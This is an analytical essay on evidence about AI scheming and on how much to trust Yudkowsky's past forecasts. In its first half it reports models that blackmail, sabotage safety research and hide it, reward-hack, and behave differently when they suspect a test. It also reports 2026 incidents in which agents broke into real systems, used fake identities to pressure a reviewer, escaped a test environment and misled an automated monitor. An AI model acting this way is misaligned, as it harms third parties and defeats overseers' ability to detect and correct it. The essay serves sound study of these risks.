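"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unintended goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers collected such stories without working out how often apt signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

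Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and language that assumes AI has beliefs and desires. In one widely cited paper, for example, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did, but it could simply have been following instructions.

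Other researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs and also to shut themselves down, then reported that some avoided shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better might waver in much the same way, and nobody would be alarmed. In the blackmail study, researchers closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the study shows models can produce blackmail, but not how often they would in a less contrived situation.

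They are right about frequency, but Anthropic ran the study to look for failures of its safety training. One clear failure is enough to refute the claim that trained models always refuse to do such things. Controls matter much more for estimating how likely a failure is. Willison (2026) quotes one of Anthropic's alignment researchers as saying the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". That is a reasonable aim for a demonstration, and another reason not to treat 96% as a forecast.

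The objection to describing AI systems as having beliefs and desires seems weaker. Summerfield and colleagues point out that an actor who plays a gangster may be harmless off stage. But an AI with access to a real company's email could do damage while playing a part. Describing what its character wants may also be the best way to predict what it will do.

A follow-up gives a better idea of how much depends on the scenario. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 20 times each through a scenario in which a fictional AI laboratory goes ahead with an experiment the model has objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them. One other model hid its interference once, and the other ten never did in 200 runs, although many interfered openly.

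The scenario alone therefore doesn't make every model deceive people. But Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and refined the scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, so they warn against ranking models by these rates.

### Training that changed the behaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. This was enough for chatbots, but not for models that could send emails and pursue goals on their own. Kutasov and colleagues think the models treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AI behaves in fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

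This is a small example of the kind of failure Yudkowsky and Soares warn about, because a method that worked under old conditions failed under new ones. It also fits Barnett and colleagues' account, since researchers found the failure in a test set in a fictional company and could then try to fix it. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

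| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of those examples | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users on ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

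The advice result is the most informative. In those examples the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, yet training on them changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. Reaching the same rate also took about 1/28 as much data as it did with the temptation examples. Training on advice shouldn't have worked if training could teach a model only to pass tests like the ones it had practised.

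In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories of AI behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results.

After training on the temptations themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Sonnet 4.5's score on the blackmail test was therefore a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour.

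Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

### What a model can learn from cheating

Anthropic had studied that problem in a late 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting the reward for a task without doing it as intended, for example by making a program's tests report success when the program doesn't work. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks with known loopholes.

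The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways they had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent. When researchers instead told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared.

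This result supports the premise that training can produce tendencies that developers neither wanted nor directly rewarded, but it is weaker support for the idea that those tendencies will be alien. Permission to cheat shouldn't matter much to a system that has simply acquired a strange new goal. The effect of permission makes more sense if the model had learned from human writing that someone who breaks one rule is likely to break others. The researchers also supplied the tricks and chose tasks with loopholes, so the 12% doesn't show how often ordinary training would go wrong like this.

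### Do failures become more coherent?

An AI that fails differently every time poses a different danger from one that steadily pursues the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

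Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 when all of the error is consistent and 1 when none of it is.

In tests of several leading models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This was true even when comparing a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so it wasn't only because hard questions take longer. Model size had a less consistent effect. In one family, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

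Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, this undermines the classic argument, which depends on an AI steering towards the same outcome over a long time.

The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even if the consistent error, measured by bias², doesn't fall. For example, if bias² stays at 0.01 while variance rises from 0.01 to 0.03, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%.

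The ratio also leaves out successes, because they add nothing to the error. An agent that completes a ten-hour task has steered towards one outcome for ten hours. MIRI's prediction that AI will look more goal-oriented as it gets better at long tasks is about such successes as well as failures.

The questions also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could dominate as models become more capable. The model that learned to cheat is an example of developers rewarding the wrong thing.

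### Real targets in 2026

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during several security tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July test in which AISI ran seven models 122 times on difficult cybersecurity exercises, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters turned off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

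Anthropic found four incidents in its own security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it to them, and they broke into real systems. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI says this happened because the models were trying to complete security tests. OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour.

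Nobody had told the agent in AISI's test to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of pursuing a hard task, which fits the claim that an ordinary goal can give an AI reasons to use means its developers don't want. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within the rules, but AISI saw similar behaviour in runs without that error. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so these agents could keep pursuing a task for a long time. But Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal beyond the exercise, and some of them tried to stop.

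The incidents also bear on the difference between knowing what people value and caring about it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library. Anthropic later replayed parts of this incident and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it hardly changed its actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

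Claude Opus 4.7 was more responsive to prohibitions. When Anthropic replayed points from the model's incident, the model acted against a real company about 69% of the time. A notice forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions only read information. Opus 4.7 had not asked whether it had permission, but a firmer instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

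Barnett and colleagues can point out that these systems misbehaved while still too weak to do great harm, and that people noticed. In terms of the five-stage example, the chance of a visible failure was well above zero. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. AISI adds that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

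None of this shows that models misbehave more as they become more capable. In a separate analysis of cheating in its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as capability increased. It concluded that the details of training make a large difference.

### When a model suspects a test

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the security exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Because the exercise really was a simulation, Anthropic is cautious about applying this result to the real world.

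The fall from 80% to 30% looks like the step-by-step correction that Barnett and colleagues expect. But a model can also get a better result by recognising that it is being tested and behaving well only for that reason.

Suspicion of being tested could in principle explain the whole improvement. Suppose a new model never misbehaved when it suspected a test, but otherwise misbehaved 80% of the time. If it suspected a test in 62.5% of runs, its overall rate would fall to 30%, even though it behaved no better in situations it took to be real.

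Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better, though. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. But Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the fictional laboratory in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and 4 of the 8 in which it didn't, a difference too small to mean much.

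In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which is the opposite of what the imaginary model does. A model may behave better if it expects someone to judge its conduct, but worse if it concludes that no real person can get hurt. Researchers who record only whether a model suspects a test will mix these two effects.

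A model's account of its situation isn't reliable either. In July, Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5, because the model had ignored strong evidence that the internet was real and had kept attacking in the replays. The model's reasoning also led one of Anthropic's automated monitors to conclude that nothing harmful was happening.

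The comparison with economics is closest here because some AI models respond to signs that they are being tested, much as workers in Lucas's argument respond to the policy that economists are trying to evaluate. Test results can therefore stop predicting real behaviour even if a model becomes no more powerful. Researchers can study this problem safely by changing the signs of a test and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes too.

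Researchers can also make tests harder for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios that models couldn't reliably tell from real use, and found no confirmed sabotage. In another set of tests, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but couldn't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test.

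### Which premises the evidence reaches

The evidence supports two premises in the case for danger. The first is that training can leave a model with tendencies its developers didn't intend, as the cheating study and the blackmail tests show. The second is that capable agents sometimes use deception or break into other systems to complete ordinary tasks. The real incidents are better evidence for the second premise than the blackmail tests are, because nobody designed the incidents to produce misconduct.

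The claim that an AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict, however developers train it, now looks weaker. Training models to give good advice improved their conduct in very different situations, and researchers could explain why the earlier training had failed. These results concern behaviour, so they don't rule out hidden aims, but they should surprise anyone who expects training to have arbitrary results. The incidents also count against the idea that dangerous tendencies will stay hidden until an AI can win against humans, at least in systems like these.

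There is still little evidence that AI has lasting aims of its own. Mythos 5 was trying to finish a security exercise, and would presumably have stopped once it had the answer. The classic argument depends on an AI whose aims extend far beyond its task, so that it would gain from permanent control. A system that pursued the same unassigned aim across unrelated tasks, even when this lowered its score on each one, would be evidence of such aims.

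No current experiment can show what an AI would do if it really could overpower everyone, because no current AI has had that option. A simulation doesn't solve the problem, because the model might recognise that it is in a simulation, or might lack the aims that a later model will have. These experiments also don't show how much power superior intelligence would bring.

How well a method survives small changes in conditions is some evidence of how well it will survive a larger one. Claude's safety training failed when models moved from conversation to using tools, and Anthropic had to repair it. But the effect of training Claude on documents about its principles survived later reinforcement learning. A method that got through many such changes without repair would deserve more trust than one that needed fixing each time. Yudkowsky and Soares could say which changes they would count, and how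 many a method would have to survive before they raised their estimate of its chance of working on the first try. Barnett and colleagues could say how many failures would make them lower their estimate.

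## How far a theorist's past record should count

Few people have time to check every argument about AI risk, so most give some weight to people who have thought about it longer. Yudkowsky has probably thought about it longer than anyone. Whether his judgement deserves extra weight depends partly on how accurate his past judgements have been.

Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* in 2022, mostly in response to Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity", which treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. That essay contained few new arguments but had a large effect on its readers, so Garfinkel concluded that many of them were deferring to Yudkowsky. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the preceding months, but another doubted that many readers had finished them.

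Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He argued that if the risk is nearer 5% than 99%, excessive alarm could draw people away from other dangers, harm their mental health and make the field look like a cult.

### Garfinkel's examples

The two clearest examples date from around the turn of the century. In the essay where he predicted nanotechnology by 2010, Yudkowsky also expected it to cause human extinction by default. Garfinkel understands this to be a large part of why Yudkowsky founded the institute that became MIRI, since Yudkowsky thought only a superintelligence could deal with the danger in time. In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass people by 2020 at the latest, and most likely by about 2010, but the team never built it. The institute also worked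 on a programming language for the purpose, Flare, and promised in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language realistically could.

Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, but Garfinkel still counts it because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current forecast about AI. In both, Yudkowsky predicts that a new technology will soon kill everyone, with a confidence that few other people share.

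The other examples are more debatable. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% by the early 2010s, when the published arguments relied heavily on a sudden jump in AI's power. Garfinkel thinks those arguments had such large gaps that they didn't justify so high a figure. He also listed Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments, but after reading the comments he said he might drop that example.

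Garfinkel called his examples of Yudkowsky's bad forecasts "cherry-picked" and said a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He later said he had planned to argue that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career, but dropped the claim when he realised he couldn't defend it. He also conceded that he had done too little to weigh the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's expertise.

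Selection like this can make a list of mistakes much weaker evidence. Suppose a good forecaster gets 20% of his bold claims badly wrong, a poor one gets 50% badly wrong, and each has made 30. If a critic picks six of a forecaster's claims at random and all six are badly wrong, that favours the forecaster being poor rather than good by about 244 to 1. If the critic instead searches all 30 claims for six bad ones, he will almost certainly find them if the forecaster is poor, but he will also find them 57% of the time if the forecaster is good, so finding them favours "poor" by less than two to one. Garfinkel's list is therefore a fair reply to people who say that Yudkowsky's record is exceptionally good, but it can't show that the record is worse than other people's.

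Some readers thought that citing Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast was like bringing up someone's silly high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few young people start an organisation and spend years acting on such a belief. One commenter counted this in Yudkowsky's favour, and thought less of a student who holds an alarming belief and does nothing about it. That is a good reason to admire his seriousness, but it has no bearing on whether his probabilities were too high.

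### The 2008 debate, claim by claim

A critic can avoid cherry-picking by choosing one document and scoring every claim in it that later events bear on. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) does this for *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the two men's 2008 exchange and some later material. "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving itself until it far surpasses everything else. For each claim, the review judges whether a believer in Hanson's view or in Yudkowsky's would have been more surprised by what happened.

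Christiano and the writer Zack Davis had made shorter assessments in 2022 in comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. The table shows what each man expected and where the question stands in December 2026.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the breakthrough? | A small team | A whole economy of firms sharing their advances | Open, but looks much better for Hanson |
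| What does progress depend on most? | Insight | Hardware and accumulated knowledge | Hanson was closer, by less than in 2023 |
| Is hand-built knowledge promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky was right |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Open, but looks much better for Yudkowsky |
| When will AI match people? | No particular decade | In roughly 300 years | Open, but Hanson's figure looks far too long |
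| How fast is the final jump? | Weeks or hours | Fast, but across the whole economy | Open |

Christiano wrote in 2022 that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts, and that nine people taking over the world looked even less likely than it had in 2008. He thought people were now asking a different question, whether a $10 trillion company could suddenly grow to $300 trillion. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. The next year Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and Habryka agreed that this was evidence against his view.

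Investment in AI infrastructure has grown since then and is on track for $650 to $700 billion in 2026, according to *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026). A small team could still make the last breakthrough, perhaps with AI doing most of its work. But Christiano thought that a team made more productive by AI tools fitted Hanson's picture better, especially because companies sell those tools to everyone.

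Yudkowsky considered insight more important than hardware for AI. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to use old methods "more vigorously".

The reviewer thinks this is more or less how modern AI began. In 2012 the image-recognition system AlexNet succeeded mainly because its designers ran a much larger neural network on graphics chips. The computing power used to train AI then doubled about every six months until 2020. Anyone who had believed Yudkowsky would have found those years very surprising.

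More recent evidence is more favorable to him. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in AI's capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) used OpenAI's data to show that its models' error in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The standard relation between error and computing power would suggest a slowdown instead, and better methods probably explain much of the difference.

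This supports Yudkowsky's view that insight matters a great deal, but not his view that it needs little hardware. A desktop doing a hundred billion operations a second would take about 30 million years to do $10^{26}$ of them. His estimate was for running a mind, which takes far less computation than training one, but he saw no need for a huge training run because he expected programmers to write the mind. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, which a team in a basement couldn't afford.

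These results also don't show how many insights AI needed, because a faster fall in prediction error could come from either a few large ideas or many small ones. Yudkowsky guessed about ten insights, and at one point only one or two, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones. In 2023 the reviewer sided with Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as a hundred or so little improvements on GPT-3.

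Hanson's clearest mistake was about Cyc, a project whose staff have entered millions of facts by hand as logical statements. He predicted that AI able to use Cyc would arrive well before AI able to use ordinary human writing. Davis thinks language models clearly refute this, along with Hanson's remark that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. Yudkowsky had proposed replacing all the English names in Cyc with meaningless symbols to see what it could still do. He expected it to retain some simple mathematics but no knowledge of the real world.

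On a closely related question, though, Hanson was right that AI would need the knowledge people had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky thought a good enough architecture could do without much of it. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, so they use that knowledge, but in a form Hanson had dismissed. Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for fast progress by narrow tools. DeepMind's later system for StarCraft II, a more complicated game, needed human games to get started. The reviewer did not score this question.

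Hanson thought that brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it on a computer, was slightly more likely to come first than other kinds of human-level AI. Nobody has done it, and AI is much further along. Christiano wrote in 2022 that the question wasn't settled but "the writing is on the wall". Even if AI does come first, this would improve Yudkowsky's record relative to Hanson's only a little. If Hanson gave emulation a 55% chance of coming first, he gave AI 45%, so even a rival who had been certain of AI would have given the correct outcome only 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times the probability Hanson did. That is a little over one bit of evidence in the rival's favor.

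To estimate AI timelines, Hanson asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in 20 years, then extrapolated. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, said 5%, which at a steady pace implies 400 years for the whole distance. Christiano, who called Hanson's method "crazy", tried ten of Mitchell's letter puzzles on an OpenAI model in 2022, and it got nine right.

In the debate, Yudkowsky said neither of them knew which decade AI would arrive in. That statement has held up much better than the estimate of 300 years, but it ruled out very little. Anyone who had trusted his 2001 forecast instead would have expected superhuman AI around 2010.

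Yudkowsky predicted that at some point an AI would become vastly more capable within weeks or hours. Garfinkel cites a passage in which Yudkowsky seems to accept that the economy might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. The full quotation, which Garfinkel gives in a note, is more cautious. Hanson had suggested the figure, and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected the AI to need some years to reach the critical point.

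Progress has sped up, but not on that scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration around the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering, although one of its four measures shows none. Companies made several changes in the same few months, including more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning, so it is hard to attribute the acceleration to any one of them. AI also already speeds up AI research, by a factor of about 1.7 according to the AI Futures Project's estimate, though it can't yet replace the researchers. This resembles the gradual build-up Christiano expects, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because the weeks or hours he describes would begin at a threshold that nobody has reached.

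### Adding up the score

Christiano and the 2023 reviewer judged most of these claims similarly, but Christiano thought Yudkowsky's overall view looked better than Hanson's, while the reviewer gave Hanson a slight edge. They disagreed partly because they counted different claims.

Hanson won three of the five claims the reviewer listed as relatively clear, but two of those three were nearly the same question. Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems could easily share what they had learned, or that an improvement to one would help many others. The reviewer gave both points to Hanson because almost everyone now builds on the same kind of network, the transformer. Counting these two claims as one and adding the question of timelines gives Yudkowsky a three-to-two lead. Also adding the question of small teams ties them at three each. Some readers also rejected the verdict on sharing, since companies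 usually still train new language models from scratch.

Davis, who thought Hanson had done badly on Cyc, warned that this exercise is very different from a forecasting record. Anyone clever enough to defend a view can usually explain why later events shouldn't have surprised its supporters. A reader of the 2023 review suggested, more harshly, that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still disagree about how it turned out after its time has passed.

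Theorists' memories of their past arguments can also be unreliable. Yudkowsky has said that GPT-3 vindicated his argument to Hanson that people design cars without having a special brain region for it. The reviewer searched the volume but couldn't find this argument, though Yudkowsky did make some similar claims there.

Which predictions a theorist got right matters more than how many. Yudkowsky was right that general learning would beat hand-built knowledge, but wrong about how much hardware it would take. Neither result shows what goals a superintelligence would have, so neither supports his estimate of the risk of extinction.

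The reviewer concludes more broadly that people should rely on ideas that have already yielded successful predictions. Hanson reasoned from the economics of earlier technologies when he expected designs to converge, and Yudkowsky reasoned from human evolution when he expected hardware to matter little. The reviewer's advice is a reasonable default, but it didn't keep Hanson from trusting Cyc or extrapolating 300 years from a small survey.

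### Does originality earn deference?

Ngo, who had pressed Yudkowsky the year before for successful predictions, thought Garfinkel's conclusion was badly wrong. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but called him one of the world's few best thinkers on a very difficult topic. Most people have no embarrassing forecasts about AI because they never made big claims about it, and Ngo thinks a mixed record comes with breaking new ground. He sees deference as mainly useful for choosing which ideas to take seriously, since there are far more than anyone can examine.

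Garfinkel replied that being an original thinker is different from giving reliable probabilities. The first person to take seriously the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers may also be attached to their ideas, and some may have been early because they were more confident than the evidence justified. By 2022 hardly anyone in Garfinkel's community still doubted that AI risk deserved attention, so the important question was how large the risk was.

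Alignment researcher Rohin Shah added that people making decisions today need probabilities. For example, a charitable funder might ask whether to move nearly all its pandemic-prevention money to AI risk. Ngo answered that few decisions depend on whether Yudkowsky's probabilities are twice as high as they should be.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on existential risk, disagreed. In nuclear policy, for example, every available strategy might itself lead to war. Suppose a strategy lowers the risk of war by one percentage point if some theory is right and raises it by two if the theory is wrong. On average, the strategy lowers the risk by 0.7 points at 90% confidence in the theory but raises it by 0.65 points at 45% confidence. Ngo said that, at least in alignment, he would avoid working on anything so finely balanced.

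**Ngo's calculation.** Ngo defended his position with one of Shah's examples, an organisation that would try to solve Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could do more research. Ngo assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are true. He supposed that Yudkowsky gives them 90% and that he himself gives them 10%. Someone choosing which of the two to trust completely would face a ninefold difference. But a more careful person might halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, give the result 30% of the weight, and give the other 70% to researchers who agree with Ngo:

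$$0.3 \times (0.9 \times 0.5) + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.205$$

Ignoring Yudkowsky gives the organisation an estimated value of 0.1. Deferring to him only doubles that estimate, a difference Ngo considered small compared with a funder's other uncertainties.

Shah thought Ngo's calculation was a "crazy way" to compare projects. It leaves out disagreement about how much good a project would do if its supporters are right. If one person is 70% sure that the case for treating children for worms is right and another is 50% sure, then by the same method they could disagree about the treatment's value by a factor of only 1.4.

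**Shah's counterexample.** Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. Work to prevent human extinction from a pandemic matters only if AI doesn't kill everyone first, so if the chance of doom from AI is $p$, such work keeps $1-p$ of the value it would otherwise have. That is one part in 10,000 at 99.99%, and more than half at Shah's own estimate, which was below 50%.

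The next table applies Ngo's averaging method to Shah's example. It shows how much of its value the pandemic work keeps for two funders. One adopts an adviser's figure, while the other gives that figure a weight of 30% and gives the remaining 70% to other people's figure of 50%.

| Adviser's chance of doom | Funder adopts the figure | Funder gives it 30% weight |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 35% |
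| 95% | 5% | 36.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Ngo was describing funders who defer partly to a theorist. The theorist's precise figure hardly matters to them, because their estimate still depends mostly on their other advisers. Garfinkel was worried about people who adopt the figure as their own. For them, moving from 95% to 99.99% makes the remaining probability 500 times smaller.

Yudkowsky tends to give figures like 99.99% for the chance of doom "without miracles", meaning if none of his claims is too pessimistic. For this reason, one commenter guessed that his overall estimate may have been nearer 95%. Quoting a probability this way is risky, because a reader who misses the condition would, in this example, put the chance of avoiding doom at 0.01% instead of 5%, which is too low by a factor of 500.

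Averaging can also let the person with the boldest claim largely decide the result. If an adviser with 1% of the weight says a project is worth a thousand times what everyone else thinks, the average is about eleven times everyone else's figure. Ngo's later proposal avoids this by dividing resources among worldviews instead of averaging estimates of value. Each worldview's share is spent on whatever is most important according to that worldview.

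Shah accepted this as a reasonable model, but pointed out that the shares then matter a lot. Raising Yudkowsky's from 10% to 20% would double the resources allocated to his worldview. Ngo replied that the field didn't know how to use more money anyway. Shah answered that the shares would also affect which ideas newcomers study and what campaigners ask governments to do.

They also disagreed about how to set the shares. Ngo wanted to judge people by how well their past advice would have worked, using their predictions as a rough guide. Someone might correctly predict that computing power would drive AI but give useless advice because he believes nobody can change the future. Yudkowsky's main advice was to start alignment research early, which Ngo thinks was clearly good.

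Shah agreed that past advice is the most relevant evidence, scoring it 7 out of 10 for relevance, compared with 3 for a person's stated beliefs. But he gave past advice only 1 out of 10 for ease of evaluation, compared with 5 for beliefs. Yudkowsky's early warnings probably helped, but Shah had heard several machine-learning researchers dismiss the whole subject as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky", and other people might have started the field if Yudkowsky hadn't.

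The 2008 debate suggests a way to use both kinds of evidence. Yudkowsky chose an important subject decades early and was right that AI would learn generally. He was much less reliable about who would build it, how and when, and he tended to be overconfident. His record is a good reason to read his arguments before most other people's, but it gives little reason to adopt his probability estimates.

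### The reappraisals of 2026

By 2026 AI had advanced so far that some people wanted to give the early theorists much more credit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI in the early 2010s, asked Claude how well four influential documents from before 2015 had held up. By his summary, Claude judged that Yudkowsky's 2006 paper on AI risk and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were mostly right about the nature of the problem but mostly wrong about what the technology would look like. Claude also found that some of the drives Omohundro described had appeared, although in systems unlike the ones he expected. The fourth document was a 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser and four others, and Claude rated Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient of the five participants.

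These verdicts are plausible and fit the scoring of the 2008 debate, but they are weak evidence. Muehlhauser said he hadn't vetted them. Claude's training data already covered what had happened, and probably included years of other people's writing about the same documents. Dario Amodei, who now runs the company that makes Claude, also took part in the 2013 conversation. Muehlhauser chose documents that people still consider significant, so the average leaves out theorists with now-forgotten warnings, who might have lowered it.

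In 2015, Matthews attended an effective altruism conference as a journalist, then worried in a Vox article that AI was distracting the movement from the world's poor. He now calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He had assumed that mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for AI if it were so important, but he has since concluded that those institutions are worse at prediction than he thought.

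He cites recent forecasts to support his new trust. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came out of this community, predicted AI's progress in 2025 very accurately, though they expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of AI investment for 2026, which now looks too low. These forecasts are better evidence than the old essays because they gave figures in advance. But Cotra's earlier model of AI timelines gave dates that now look too late, so this group's record depends on which forecasts one picks.

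Selection affects Matthews's memories as well. He recalls meeting Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris at the conference, all of whom became prominent in AI, and admits he doesn't remember everyone he met. Suppose 200 groups each focus on a different technology, and each technology has a 1% chance of transforming the world. The chance that at least one group turns out to be right is 87%, and its members will look prescient even if they chose at random. Matthews mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, as a case where similar speculation went badly wrong. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast, which he made before he became known for warning about AI, is another.

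Matthews's main claim still holds because he is careful about what he got wrong, which was dismissing the possibility that AI would matter enormously. The people he now trusts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Their success is a good reason to listen to their next surprising claim, but it doesn't show which of them is right about the danger.

Evidence that AI will transform the world can still justify more worry, even if it doesn't show whether the outcome will be safe. Suppose someone in 2015 gave an 80% chance that AI would never matter much, 15% that it would transform the world safely, and 5% that it would transform the world and then destroy it. If she now rules out the first possibility and has learned nothing else, the other two rise to 75% and 25%. Her estimate of disaster is five times as high, but she still thinks a safe outcome is three times as likely. To change that ratio,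 she needs evidence that is more likely under one outcome than the other, such as how AI agents behave when they have a chance to break the rules.
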